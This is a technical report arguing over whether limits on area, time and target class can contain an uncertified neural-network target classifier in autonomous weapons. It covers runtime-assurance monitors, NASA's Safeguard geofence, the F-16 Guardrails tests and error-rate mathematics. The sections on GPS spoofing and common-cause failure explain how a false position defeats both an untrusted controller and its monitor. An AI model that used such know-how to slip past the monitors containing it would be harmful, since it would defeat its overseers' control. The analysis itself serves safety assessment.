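# Containing an uncertified target classifier with limits on area, time and target class

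## What is an uncertified target classifier, and what does it mean to contain it?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention after a person activates it. Its sensors detect heat, shape, movement or radio signals, and it attacks when the readings fit a general "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. This definition and the term "target profile" come from the International Committee of the Red Cross's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). The weapon's target classifier is the software that decides from sensor data whether an object is a given kind of target. Engineers used to write the classifier's criteria themselves, but increasingly they train a neural network on example images, and the training produces the criteria.

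A target classifier is uncertified when nobody has shown, with the evidence its intended use would normally require, that its error rate stays below a stated level. An army can keep a weapon with such a classifier in storage until somebody has shown this, or it can contain the classifier. Containing it means using it as it is but confining the weapon to an area, giving it a short time to act, allowing it only certain kinds of target, and making it break off when a condition fails. These limits are appealing because a commander can state them, and an engineer can test them, without understanding the neural network.

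Weapons of this kind are already in use. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, relays a New York Times report of a Russian attack in July 2026 with no human in the loop. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a Ukrainian test around mid-2024 in which ten drones cut their radio link, searched for targets and struck, though the claim comes from one drone developer and Kyiv has not confirmed it. In a test in Sweden in January 2026, a drone ranked several objects, chose an armoured engineering vehicle and dropped explosives on it. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), people set the parameters, and a standby pilot never had to intervene. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, adds that the drone relied on a map drawn by a human. If the map marked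 where the drone was allowed to attack, it was the simplest kind of containment limit.

### From sensor to attack

A guided weapon's seeker steers it onto a target. *The Application of Deep Learning Algorithms to Longwave Infrared Missile Seekers* (Westlake, 2021) divides a modern infrared seeker into an imager, which captures radiation from the scene, and an algorithm, which has to find the target in the image. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) describes the full sequence for a munition that searches a wide area, detects objects, classifies them and attacks. Detection means noticing that something is there, and classification means deciding what it is. With no human in the sequence, classifying an object as a target also releases the weapon, "thereby authorizing an attack", in the paper's words.

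In an older seeker each step follows a written recipe. One detection method that Westlake describes slides two concentric frames across the infrared image and scores every position by

C = [(μ_T − μ_B)² + σ_T²] / σ_B

where μ_T is the mean brightness inside the inner frame, μ_B is the mean brightness in the band around it, σ_T² is the variance inside the inner frame and σ_B is the standard deviation in the band. A warm ship on a cold sea scores high. The software then cuts the patch out of its background, measures a few properties of it, such as how elongated it is or how its peak brightness compares with its average, and assigns a class from those measurements.

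Template matching is another way to recognize a target. In the US patent *Automatic target recognition system*, a processor converts the scene into spatial frequencies and multiplies it by stored filters that represent the target. This produces a correlation surface, with high values where the scene and filter match. A second processor uses that surface to find the target's coordinates and sends them to the missile's tracker.

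An engineer can inspect either type of seeker. If it misclassifies an oil platform as a frigate, the engineer can look up the scores that led to the label and change the rule or the template.

A convolutional neural network, the usual kind of learned image classifier, has layers of small numerical filters whose values nobody writes down in advance. During training the network labels example images, a loss function scores each label against the right answer, and a procedure called backpropagation nudges every value in the direction that lowers the loss. After many rounds the criteria exist only as thousands or millions of numbers. Anyone can print the numbers, but the printout will not tell them which feature of a picture makes the network output "frigate". (The division is not perfectly clean. Westlake cites an anti-ship algorithm that measures six hand-picked shape features and then feeds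 them to a small trained network, which sorts ships from decoys.)

Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), a developer's account of a drone it tested in Sweden at −18 °C, illustrates how little hardware a learned classifier needs. A compact detection network runs on a small Nvidia computer, takes about 30 milliseconds per frame and detects three kinds of vehicle: missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles. For each detection it outputs a class, a box around the object, a confidence and a time. Other modules estimate the object's position, rank the candidates by a weighted score and steer the drone. The software infers distance from the expected apparent size of a vehicle of that class, so an object with the wrong label is likely to get the wrong position too.

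### What certification would require

Certifying a component means accepting, on evidence and with the authority to do so, that it meets written requirements for a stated use. For a target classifier, the central requirement would be a maximum error rate, such as one wrong label per hundred look-alikes. Look-alikes are objects that are not lawful or intended targets but that the software could classify as targets. About 300 look-alikes in a row without an error support a maximum error rate of 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, and a maximum of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. These figures hold only if the test objects are a fair sample of what the weapon will meet.

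That condition is hard to meet with a learned classifier. Nobody can completely specify what a tank looks like from every side, in every weather, under mud and netting, which is a large part of why engineers train a network. They have to use the test set in place of a specification, and it may lack the conditions of the battlefield. Westlake gives a figure of about 2,300 classes of military vessel in service, and the appearance of each changes with the viewing angle, the weather, its surface temperature and whatever is on deck. Because he lacked suitable infrared images, he generated 972,000 synthetic ones from ten ship models. A network trained with them, after further improvement, reached an F-score of 0.945 on a cluttered sequence of real images. (The F-score combines the share of detections that were correct with the share of ships that the network found, and 1 is perfect.) This was a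 first for synthetic data, but the score comes from only one sequence. Scaleout concedes that a fixed model, including a detector like its own, reflects the conditions of its training and will degrade with arctic terrain, camouflage or new kinds of target. An enemy who covers or fakes vehicles also creates conditions that the test set is likely to lack.

There is also no settled procedure for certifying these systems. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of target recognition in radar images, lists an evaluation framework that could certify such systems for critical missions as one of the field's unfinished tasks. Frequent updates make certification harder. Scaleout's tools can push retrained models to whole swarms without manual intervention, but *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on software-defined defence,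 notes that recertifying from scratch after every patch cannot keep pace with weekly updates.

### Missed targets and wrong attacks

A classifier that sorts objects into targets and non-targets can miss a real target, or it can label a look-alike as a target, in which case the weapon attacks the wrong object. A confusion matrix lays out the possible outcomes. In Kish and colleagues' version, P_TR is the probability that the sensor reports a target when it encounters one, and P_FTR is the probability that it correctly reports a "false target", their term for a look-alike.

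| | The object is a target | The object is a look-alike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label: target | Correct attack, P_TR | Wrong attack, 1 − P_FTR |
| Label: not a target | Missed target, 1 − P_TR | Correctly left alone, P_FTR |

Each column adds up to 1. A missed target mostly harms the attacker, who has wasted a munition or left an enemy tank in the field. Containment limits address the other error, a wrong attack, which can kill civilians or the attacker's own troops.

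The two error rates move against each other. A classifier typically produces a score, and the weapon attacks when the score passes a threshold. Lower the threshold and the munition misses fewer tanks but attacks more tractors. Kish and colleagues model the trade-off as

1 − P_FTR = P_TR / [(1 − c) P_TR + c]

where c measures the quality of the sensor and its software. At c = 1 the sensor is guessing, and higher values are better. With c = 100, the value in their examples, a munition that recognises 80 percent of the targets it encounters will wrongly label about 4 percent of the look-alikes. Set it to recognise 95 percent and the figure is 16 percent; at 99 percent it is about half.

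The value of c also depends on the munition's speed, altitude and viewing angle, so the same classifier's error rate varies with the conditions. Kish and colleagues assume that a mission planner can take the sensor's figures from its performance specification, but an uncertified classifier has no specification that a planner can trust.

### The containment argument

The case for using the weapon anyway has three premises and a conclusion:

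1. Nobody has established the classifier's error rate.
2. Engineers can establish that the weapon will obey its limits.
3. The limits keep the harm from the classifier's errors tolerable, whatever the error rate turns out to be.
4. So the weapon may be used.

Premise 1 is true by definition here. Premises 2 and 3 are the ones to test, and they call for quite different evidence.

Whether the weapon stays within its limits is an engineering question, and it seems manageable at first. "Is the munition inside the box?" can be specified briefly and completely, unlike "Is this a tank?" A trusted monitor can check this, using a simple, separately assured system that can overrule the complicated one. Civil aviation has a similar idea, the "safety net", which *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) proposes as a way to certify neural networks. But the monitor needs a correct position, and an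 enemy may be jamming or faking the satellite signals that supply it.

Whether the limits are enough depends on what is on the ground. A planner who does not know the error rate has to allow for the worst case, in which the munition attacks the first look-alike it encounters. A single-use munition can then make only one wrong attack, but a salvo of fifty can make fifty. The harm depends on what the look-alikes are and whether any are in the area at the time, which cannot be learned by testing the weapon. The ICRC similarly ties the risk to the weapon's reliability in the specific circumstances of use and warns that complex surroundings may increase it. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, is far more favourable to autonomous weapons, having worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on them (Directive 3000.09). He still offers as a rule of thumb that they are easier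 to envisage on a "cleaner" battlefield.

One can support limits on autonomous weapons without accepting the containment argument. The ICRC (2026) wants states to restrict the target types, duration, geographic scope and scale of autonomous attacks, to keep such weapons away from civilians, and to require human supervision with the means to deactivate them. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The ICRC would therefore apply the limits to weapons that are already predictable, whereas the containment argument offers them in place of knowledge about how the classifier performs.

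### The four limits and who enforces them

The area limit is the bounded region, called the engagement area, in which the weapon may attack. The time limit is the window during which it may search and attack. The target-class limit is the set of object types it may attack, such as tanks or active air-defence radars. Abort logic is the set of rules that make the weapon break off an attack or end its flight when a condition fails. After an abort, the weapon enters a safe state by ditching, disarming itself or self-destructing over a cleared place.

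Armed forces already use limits of this kind. According to the ICRC's summary of current practice, they generally use autonomous weapons only against objects such as incoming missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* cites a June 2020 report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which calls for combining three types of control, only one of which is limits on the weapon's parameters of use.

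A geofence is an engagement area or a forbidden area that the weapon itself enforces using its measured position. If the area is only marked on a commander's map and not loaded into the weapon, it is a procedural limit, which governs where and when people launch but does not constrain the weapon after launch. Horowitz imagines an air-to-air missile that switches on a computer-vision seeker after launch and homes in on whatever target it identifies, with no way for anyone to overrule it. People would have to make all judgments about place and time before launching it. That can be adequate, since the missile's fuel and launch point roughly limit where it can go. But showing that a procedural limit works requires evidence about planning and discipline, which software tests cannot provide.

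A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. One might be ordered to attack tanks inside a marked box for ten minutes, with the machine enforcing these limits, while a tracked excavator is working nearby.

| Limit | What it controls | What it does not control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The box | An excavator well outside the boundary is safe | An excavator inside the boundary |
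| Ten minutes | An excavator that arrives in minute eleven is safe | Anything in the box before then |
| Tanks only | The munition ignores whatever the classifier labels as a truck or an excavator | An excavator with the label "tank"; a friendly tank with the correct label |
| Abort logic | The munition breaks off if, for example, it loses its position signal | A confident mistake, which trips no condition |

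The classifier itself applies the tanks-only rule, so unless another sensor checks the label, the rule is no more reliable than the software it should contain. The area limit can have the same weakness near the edge of the box. If the munition estimates distance from the expected size of the class, as Scaleout's drone does, an object half as tall as a tank but labeled "tank" comes out at twice its true distance, and the software may place it on the wrong side of the line. In the middle of the box, an excavator that the classifier confidently labels "tank" in minute four satisfies every condition for an attack.

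## How can a simple, trusted system keep the weapon inside its area?

For the containment argument to hold, engineers must show that a weapon will obey its limits even though the software that flies it and picks its targets is too complex to certify. The usual approach is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and two colleagues had described by 1998 and which Sha set out again in 2001 in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, explains that the architecture switches between a complex, high-performance subsystem and a simple, high-assurance one, so the system gains the abilities of the first and keeps the safety of the second.

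Suppose, for example, that a company has a fast sorting program that nobody has verified. A short second program checks whether the output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input. If the check fails, or the fast program takes too long, a slow program that has been proved correct sorts the original list instead. The result is correct whatever the fast program does, and the company can update that program every week without repeating the proof.

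Runtime assurance applies the same idea to machines that move. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to the field, describes a Simplex design in which an unverified complex controller normally steers the machine. A monitor looks for imminent violations of a safety limit, a backup controller continuously computes a safe response, and a switch gives the backup control when the monitor detects danger. One approach relies on extensive verification of the monitor, the backup and the switch to certify a controller that could never be certified on its own. Another approach needs no verified backup because the machine keeps computing safe trajectories as it operates and can always revert to the latest one.

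The monitor on a weapon has to measure the quantity it limits without help from the untrusted component. If the autopilot supplies the position, a fault in the autopilot can both send the weapon out of its area and hide that it has left. The weapon also needs a safe state. A hovering drone can land almost anywhere, but a winged munition cannot stop in the air, so it needs somewhere to come down. The monitor must act early enough for the weapon to reach the safe state before it crosses the boundary, and how early depends on the weapon's speed and height.

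### NASA's Safeguard

On 2 August 2010, an MQ-8 Fire Scout, an unmanned US Navy helicopter, stopped responding to commands during a test and entered the protected airspace around Washington, D.C. *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, by Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues, gives this as a well-known example of the hazard that their system, Safeguard, addresses. Safeguard is an independent geofence for small and midsize drones, built at NASA's Langley Research Center on the Simplex principle.

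The case for Safeguard is a civil version of the containment argument. If a drone reliably stays where it can do little harm, regulators may be able to relax some of the requirements on the drone itself. Civil regulators also vary how reliable the containment has to be. The studies behind Safeguard considered farm drones over uninhabited fields and cargo drones in uninhabited corridors, where a malfunction inside the boundary would probably hurt nobody. An engagement area differs because a commander sends a weapon there to attack something, and there may be look-alikes beside the target.

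Many commercial drones already have a geofence, but it usually runs on the autopilot's processor and uses the autopilot's sensors, so the two fail together. Safeguard is a separate unit with its own satellite receiver, altimeter and inertial unit. (An inertial unit measures acceleration and rotation, from which software can work out movement without any outside signal.) It works as follows:

1. Before the flight, the operator loads the boundaries. Each is a closed polygon with a floor and a ceiling. There is one stay-in area, which may contain many stay-out areas.
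2. During the flight, Safeguard measures its own position and compares it with every polygon.
3. It calculates ε, the greatest distance the drone could still travel if its motors lost power at that moment. A faster or higher drone has a larger ε.
4. It uses ε to place two further lines inside the polygon itself, which is the hard boundary that the drone must never cross. The terminate boundary lies ε inside the hard boundary. The warning boundary lies farther in, at a distance that depends on ρε, where ρ is a factor greater than 1 that the operator can adjust.
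5. When the drone reaches the warning boundary, Safeguard signals the autopilot, which can still turn back. At the terminate boundary it signals a separate mechanism, which cuts the motors or opens a parachute.

If ε is 20 metres and ρ is 1.5, for example, the warning comes about 30 metres from the edge and the power cut at 20. The autopilot plays no part in the power cut, so it does not matter why the autopilot failed to turn. A larger ρ gives the autopilot more time to turn but leaves less room to fly without warnings. For stay-out areas, the warning and power-cut lines lie outside the polygon.

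The software also has to decide correctly whether a point is inside a polygon, which is harder than it looks. One of Safeguard's two methods, ray casting, draws a line outwards from the drone and counts how many edges it crosses. An odd number means that the drone is inside, but a programmer can mishandle cases such as a line that passes exactly through a corner. The other method counts how many times the boundary winds around the drone.

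The NASA team therefore wrote formal specifications of the main functions and used a theorem prover to prove that many of the smaller functions inside them were correct. The proofs assume infinitely precise numbers, which no computer has, so the team also compared the specifications with the actual code on 500 polygons, using 200 test points for each. Wherever the two disagreed about whether a point was inside the polygon, the test checked that the point was very close to an edge. The software also met NASA's standard for mission-critical software on uncrewed spacecraft, although the prototype ran on ordinary commercial hardware.

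Dill and colleagues concede that a complete formal guarantee is unattainable, but they had an exact definition of "inside the polygon" to prove the code correct against.

The team gives nine criteria for a trustworthy geofence:

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Boundary data | Someone can check that the loaded boundaries are valid and current |
| Position data | The system can always estimate its position, accurately enough to prevent a breach |
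| Situational awareness | The system keeps track of where the drone is relative to the limits |
| Detection | It monitors every boundary and recognises a coming violation in time |
| Alerting | It alerts the pilot or autopilot quickly, allowing for human reaction time |
| Avoidance | The drone stays within its limits at all times, even if the radio link is slow or absent |
| Collateral damage | The margins allow for high-energy parts that could fly beyond the boundary |
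| Interference | No interference, from inside or outside the drone, degrades performance |
| Dependencies | The reliability estimate counts any reliance on GPS, the autopilot, power or radio links |

The collateral-damage criterion concerns broken aircraft parts on a civil drone, but on a weapon it concerns the warhead. The boundary-data criterion is easy to overlook, but a geofence that works perfectly will keep a munition over the wrong area if someone enters the wrong coordinates. The interference criterion is the hardest to meet in war.

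### What the flight tests found

*SAFEGUARD*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, describes two sets of flights at Langley. In one, they repeatedly flew a drone across the edge of a rectangle with Safeguard connected to nothing, so that they could compare Safeguard's signals with the drone's actual path. They found no false alarms and no missed detections.

In the other set, they connected it. The drone followed a plan that would have taken it into a forbidden zone above a road junction at 8 metres per second. Safeguard's warning made it stop and back away. It approached twice more, getting closer each time before the warning came, because it was flying more slowly and ε had shrunk. The team then simulated a failed autopilot that did not respond to warnings. The drone flew on to the terminate boundary, where Safeguard triggered a landing that kept it out of the zone.

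Landing the test vehicle spares it but does not show how far a drone travels without power. Geuther, Glaab and colleagues (2020) measured this distance in *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report*. They made 48 flights totaling four hours, and on two of them Safeguard fired a small explosive cutter that severed the motors' power cable.

The first of these cuts did not happen as the team had planned. When the operator switched to automatic flight, the drone surged upwards, went into an emergency descent and drifted with the wind towards the boundary. The safety pilot tried to regain control. Safeguard cut the power, and the drone came down inside the boundary. The team estimated that it landed about 18 metres from the point of the cut. This unplanned failure is arguably better evidence than the scripted ones. In the second case, the drone behaved normally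 until the cut, then travelled about 15 metres as it fell from a height of just under 30 metres.

The two drones travelled about 6 and 3 metres farther than a simple free-fall calculation predicts. Geuther and colleagues attributed the difference to wind, drag and lift from propellers that were still slowing down. For a drone at 30 metres with a 15-knot wind behind it, they estimated a worst case of 21 metres, of which free fall accounts for only 12.4. A terminate boundary based on free fall alone would have been too close to the edge. The formal proofs could not have revealed this, because they concern whether the code compares distances correctly, not whether it has been given the right distance.

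Mundane details mattered too. Moving the satellite antennas from a tray under the drone to its upper deck reduced the position error several-fold.

NASA later combined Safeguard with monitors for the battery, the radio link, nearby obstacles and the people below. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, by Ancel, Moore and colleagues, reports 61 flights in which the system only recorded what it would have done, followed by 54 flights, up to October 2023, in which it could command the autopilot. The buildings and crowds were virtual, and the commands still went through the untrusted autopilot. Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that a full version would need an independent, highly assured controller in case the autopilot could no longer control the aircraft.

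### A fighter jet that turns back

Cutting the power suits a cheap drone over an empty field, but a fast aircraft with a person on board needs another way to stay inside its area. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe Guardrails, a system they tested on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter, at Edwards Air Force Base in September 2024. The system's backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn.

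As the aircraft flies, Guardrails predicts what would happen if the turn began now, and calculates the smallest safety margin, h, along the predicted path. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup command:

u = (1 − λ) u_pilot + λ u_backup, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β determines how abruptly the backup takes over. Far from any limit, h is large, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. When h falls to 0, λ reaches 1 and the backup has full control. Because control shifts gradually, the aircraft can fly along a boundary for some time without the repeated sudden interventions of a plain Simplex switch.

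Over five flights and 14 test points, the pilot tried to break through a geofence, an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a limit on g-forces, sometimes several at once. The geofence and altitude limits held every time. The aircraft exceeded the g-force limits by fractions of a g, because its control system responds in a more complicated way than the model in the software. The mathematical guarantee applies to that model, which also treats the aircraft as a point and leaves out wind. In an earlier experiment, a version for small drones stopped a quadcopter flying at more than 100 kilometres per hour before it reached a virtual wall.

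The untrusted component in the F-16 tests was a human pilot, although VISTA can also fly under AI control. The mathematics needs only mild conditions on the incoming commands, so in principle an AI could replace the human. But the tests are weaker evidence for an AI, because a test pilot tries to breach the limits in ways the testers have thought of, and a learned controller might find others.

Fourteen successes are also too few to establish a low failure rate. Even if they were a fair sample, the true rate could be as high as 19 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The case for monitors of this kind therefore rests mostly on their simplicity and on the proofs, while flights check whether the assumptions fit a real aircraft.

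### How wide a buffer a weapon needs

A weapon's buffer has to cover more than a civil drone's. A cautious planner can add up

b = e + d + r

where b is the distance that the munition must keep from the edge of its area, e is the possible error in its measured position, d is the distance it can travel after an abort, and r is the radius within which its warhead is dangerous.

In an illustrative example, not based on any particular weapon, a small loitering munition flies at 40 metres per second at a height of 300 metres. With good satellite navigation, e might be 10 metres. If the abort makes the munition drop, it falls for √(2 × 300 / 9.81) ≈ 7.8 seconds and travels about 310 metres horizontally. Half a second's delay before the abort takes effect adds 20 metres, and an allowance for wind might add 60, so d is 390 metres. With r at 100 metres, the buffer is 500 metres.

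The figure for d assumes that the munition drops when the abort triggers. A winged munition that loses only its motor will glide instead, and if it glides 10 metres for every metre it descends, it can travel 3 kilometres from that height. The abort therefore has to remove lift as well as thrust.

Turning back takes less room. The radius of a level turn is v² / (g tan φ), where v is speed, g is gravitational acceleration and φ is the bank angle. For this munition at 45 degrees, the radius is about 160 metres. But a turn needs working flight controls, so it belongs at the warning boundary, while the terminate boundary has to allow for control failure.

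If the abort reliably disarms the warhead, the planner can use the larger of d and r instead of their sum, which reduces the buffer here to 400 metres. Without that assurance, the sum is the safer choice.

The buffer runs along every side of the area. In a square with sides of length L, the fraction left for flying is

(1 − 2b/L)²

as long as b is less than half of L. With a 500-metre buffer, a 5-kilometre square keeps 64 percent of its area and a 2-kilometre square keeps 25 percent. A 1-kilometre square keeps nothing, because the buffers from opposite sides meet in the middle. The planner can recover some room by ordering the munition to fly lower. At 100 metres it would fall for only 4.5 seconds, the buffer would shrink to about 350 metres, and roughly 9 percent of the small square would become usable.

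An area of any other shape has no usable part once the buffer exceeds the radius of the largest circle that fits inside it. A 10-kilometre strip along a road has no room for this munition if the strip is 800 metres wide.

Planners have reason to prefer a small area because it contains fewer look-alikes, but a geofence can enforce a small area only for a munition that is slow, low or quick to stop.

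### When satellite navigation fails

The 10-metre position error holds only while satellite navigation works. After that, the munition has to rely on its inertial unit, which estimates movement by adding up measured accelerations. A small constant error in the measured acceleration becomes a growing error in speed and a faster-growing error in position. If the acceleration is wrong by a, the position error after t seconds is

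e(t) = e₀ + ½at²

where e₀ is the error at the moment of loss. Suppose that a is 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity. With the other terms of the buffer unchanged, the usable area shrinks like this:

| Time since loss | Position error | Buffer | Usable share of a 5 km square | Usable share of a 2 km square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 10 m | 500 m | 64% | 25% |
| 1 minute | 28 m | 518 m | 63% | 23% |
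| 3 minutes | 172 m | 662 m | 54% | 11% |
| 5 minutes | 460 m | 950 m | 38% | less than 1% |
| 10 minutes | 1,810 m | 2,300 m | less than 1% | none |

The smaller square becomes unusable after a little over five minutes and the larger one after ten and a half. The calculation overstates these times because it leaves out errors in the measured rotation, which make the position error grow with the cube of time. A better inertial unit extends these times but may cost too much for a single-use munition. A cheaper munition that estimates its movement from airspeed and heading accumulates 300 metres of error a minute in an unexpected wind of 5 metres per second.

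A geofence can keep working through a loss of satellite navigation for a while, if the monitor keeps widening the buffer and ends the flight when no usable area is left. NASA's designs are stricter. In Geuther and colleagues' tests, Safeguard had two sources of GPS data and would have ended the flight if either had failed or if they had differed too much. The later system that Ancel and colleagues tested requires an immediate landing when the number of satellites falls to a preset level of six or the horizontal uncertainty reaches 10 metres. That rule is sensible over a test range, but a munition that followed it would end its flight almost as soon as it met interference, which is common in war. An army would therefore be tempted to relax the rule.

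False positions are more dangerous than missing ones. The monitor can start to widen its buffer when the satellite receiver reports no position, but if the receiver reports a plausible but wrong one, the buffer stays at 500 metres while the true error may be many kilometres. *PCARNN–DCBF* (Yu and Scheidegger, 2025), a paper on geofences for ground vehicles, lists manipulated satellite navigation among the causes of geofence violations, along with ordinary faults such as drifting position estimates and outdated maps.

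Interference of either kind can produce a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats two protections at once. The autopilot steers by its measured position and the monitor checks the measured position, so a false signal can send the munition out of its area and also prevent the monitor from detecting it. The effect on the risk is large:

P(escape) = P(departure) × P(monitor fails, given a departure)

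Suppose the autopilot heads out of the area on one flight in 100 and the monitor fails one time in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, one flight in 100,000 escapes. But suppose one in ten of those departures comes from a false position that also misleads the monitor. About one flight in 1,000 then escapes, a hundred times as many, and further work on the monitor's software will hardly change the figure. Interference can also cover a wide region, so a salvo of fifty munitions may leave the area together.

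A second satellite receiver does little against a false satellite signal, because the same signal can reach both receivers. A source that works on a different principle helps more. Young and colleagues designed Safeguard to accept a second positioning system, and for their tests they chose one that uses small transmitters on the ground, which an attacking force can hardly install in enemy territory. An inertial unit needs no outside signal, and comparing its position with the satellite position can reveal that the satellite position is false, but only if the two differ by more than the inertial unit's error. Some drones find their position by matching camera images to a map. If a learned network does the matching, the monitor again depends on software that is hard to certify, and fog could make both the geofence and the target classifier fail.

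### Drones over the Baltic

The errors can be far larger than any buffer. On 7 May 2026 two Ukrainian drones flew out of Russian airspace into Latvia and hit an empty fuel depot near Rēzekne, 40 kilometres from the border. They damaged four storage tanks but hurt nobody (Höller, 2026, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*). Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed that his country had sent the drones and said that Russian electronic warfare had deliberately diverted them from targets in Russia. Höller calls his statement the strongest public confirmation so far that Russia uses this tactic, though Ukraine has an interest in blaming Russia.

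Drones have continued to stray. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports that at least four entered the airspace of the Baltic states in one night in November 2026, during Ukrainian strikes on Russia. The report does not establish that interference caused them to stray.

The drones that hit the depot were at least 40 kilometres from any target in Russia, or eighty times the buffer in the example above. If they had a geofence, it did not stop them. A geofence that relied on the same false position would have registered them as inside their area. An independent position source could have revealed an error of that size if its own error had stayed well below 40 kilometres after a long flight.

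### Why the method suits position and time

Despite these difficulties, position is a good quantity for a trusted monitor to check, because the weapon can measure it without using the classifier. Yu and Scheidegger point out that a geofence can work from position alone, without visual cues. A monitor can use a munition's position, velocity and height to predict where it will come down, whatever label the classifier has given the object ahead.

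The time limit is even easier to enforce. The monitor needs a clock, and a cheap quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by about 12 milliseconds in ten minutes. At 40 metres per second, the munition travels about half a metre in those 12 milliseconds. The clock counts the minutes since launch without an outside signal, so interference with navigation does not affect it.

Runtime assurance has mostly dealt with physical limits like these. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work focused on goals such as avoiding collisions and staying on the drivable surface, and extends the approach to whether a vehicle can still complete its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget. A monitor can calculate all of these from measurements and a map, but determining whether the object ahead is a tank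 requires the classifier or an independent check of its identity.

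## How much do limits on area and time lower the chance of attacking the wrong object?

A contained weapon can attack the wrong object in two places. Inside its engagement area, only the classifier stands between a look-alike and the warhead. Outside the area, the monitor must have failed as well. A single-use munition attacks at most once, so the two risks add up:

P(wrong attack) = P(wrong attack inside) + P(wrong attack outside)

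A better monitor lowers only the second term. The two terms need separate calculations, and they turn out to differ enormously in size.

### Outside the area

A munition can leave the area only if its flight software steers it out and the monitor fails to stop it. For most pairs of programs, multiplying the two failure probabilities underestimates the chance that both fail, because some situations are hard for both. If each program fails once in 1,000 demands, the pair will generally fail together more often than once in a million.

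*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) identifies a case in which multiplying probabilities is sound. The work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many to plausibly claim that it has no faults, so it was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and simple enough that it might have no design faults.

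Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that B contains any fault that could ever make it fail critically. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about a faulty B, namely that it fails every time A does. The pair can then fail only if A fails and B is faulty, so

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

The probabilities can be multiplied because whether B contains a fault does not depend on the demand, so learning that B is faulty does not change the probability that A will fail this time. If both systems are complex, a failure of A suggests that the demand is hard, which makes B more likely to fail too.

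This independence holds only if p_A and p_B are known. In practice assessors estimate them, and one misunderstanding about what the system should do can make both estimates wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for faults common to both systems. If C is 1 in 100,000, p_A is 1 in 1,000 and p_B is 1 in 100, the total risk is about 2 in 100,000. C accounts for half of that, so a flawless B would only halve the risk.

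A weapon's geofence is closer to a monitor that watches a continuously operating system. For that kind of monitor, they use a similar term, M, for failures in shared parts such as sensors. In the earlier autopilot example, the product is one escape in 100,000 flights, but false satellite positions make M about one in 1,000. An escaped munition might still classify everything correctly, but a cautious planner will count every escape as a wrong attack because nobody has checked what lies outside the geofence.

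Littlewood and Rushby also warn that even a perfect monitor is only as good as the property it monitors. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible, and therefore as a sign of a broken data bus. The aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instruments. The monitor met its specification, but the specification was a poor guide to whether the bus had failed. Position is a similarly poor guide to whether a munition is attacking the right object.

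### Inside the area

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on runtime assurance for autonomous vehicles, likewise states that a safety layer's guarantee does not cover failures the layer neither monitors nor controls. If a car's lane detection is faulty, for example, the car may drift into opposing traffic even though the safety layer is working as designed.

The classifier works alone inside its area. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) calls this a single-channel design, in which the complex component must meet the entire safety requirement by itself. The paper notes that no broadly accepted technique exists for determining the failure rate of a learned component. It also says that the risk of a single channel may be acceptable where the safety requirements are minimal, perhaps because the system has a limited scope of use. For a target classifier, the relevant scope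 is the number of look-alikes it encounters.

Kish and colleagues provide a way to calculate the effect. Their munition flies at speed v for a time T and searches a strip of width w, so it covers an area wvT. Look-alikes lie scattered at random with an average density α, which gives an expected number of

N = αwvT

The actual number varies around this average. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for objects scattered independently, the probability of meeting exactly k look-alikes is e^(−N) N^k / k!. If f is the false-positive rate, the share of look-alikes that the classifier labels as targets, the munition leaves all k alone with probability (1 − f)^k. Multiplying the two expressions and adding up over every possible k gives

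P(no wrong attack) = e^(−fN) = e^(−f·α·w·v·T)

This is the result when there is no real target. Now put one target in the area, equally likely to be anywhere. The munition attacks the first object that the classifier labels as a target, so it reaches the real target only if it has not already spent itself on a look-alike. Averaged over all the places where the target might be, the results are

P(correct attack) = P_TR × (1 − e^(−fN)) / (fN)

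P(wrong attack) = 1 − P(correct attack) − (1 − P_TR) × e^(−fN)

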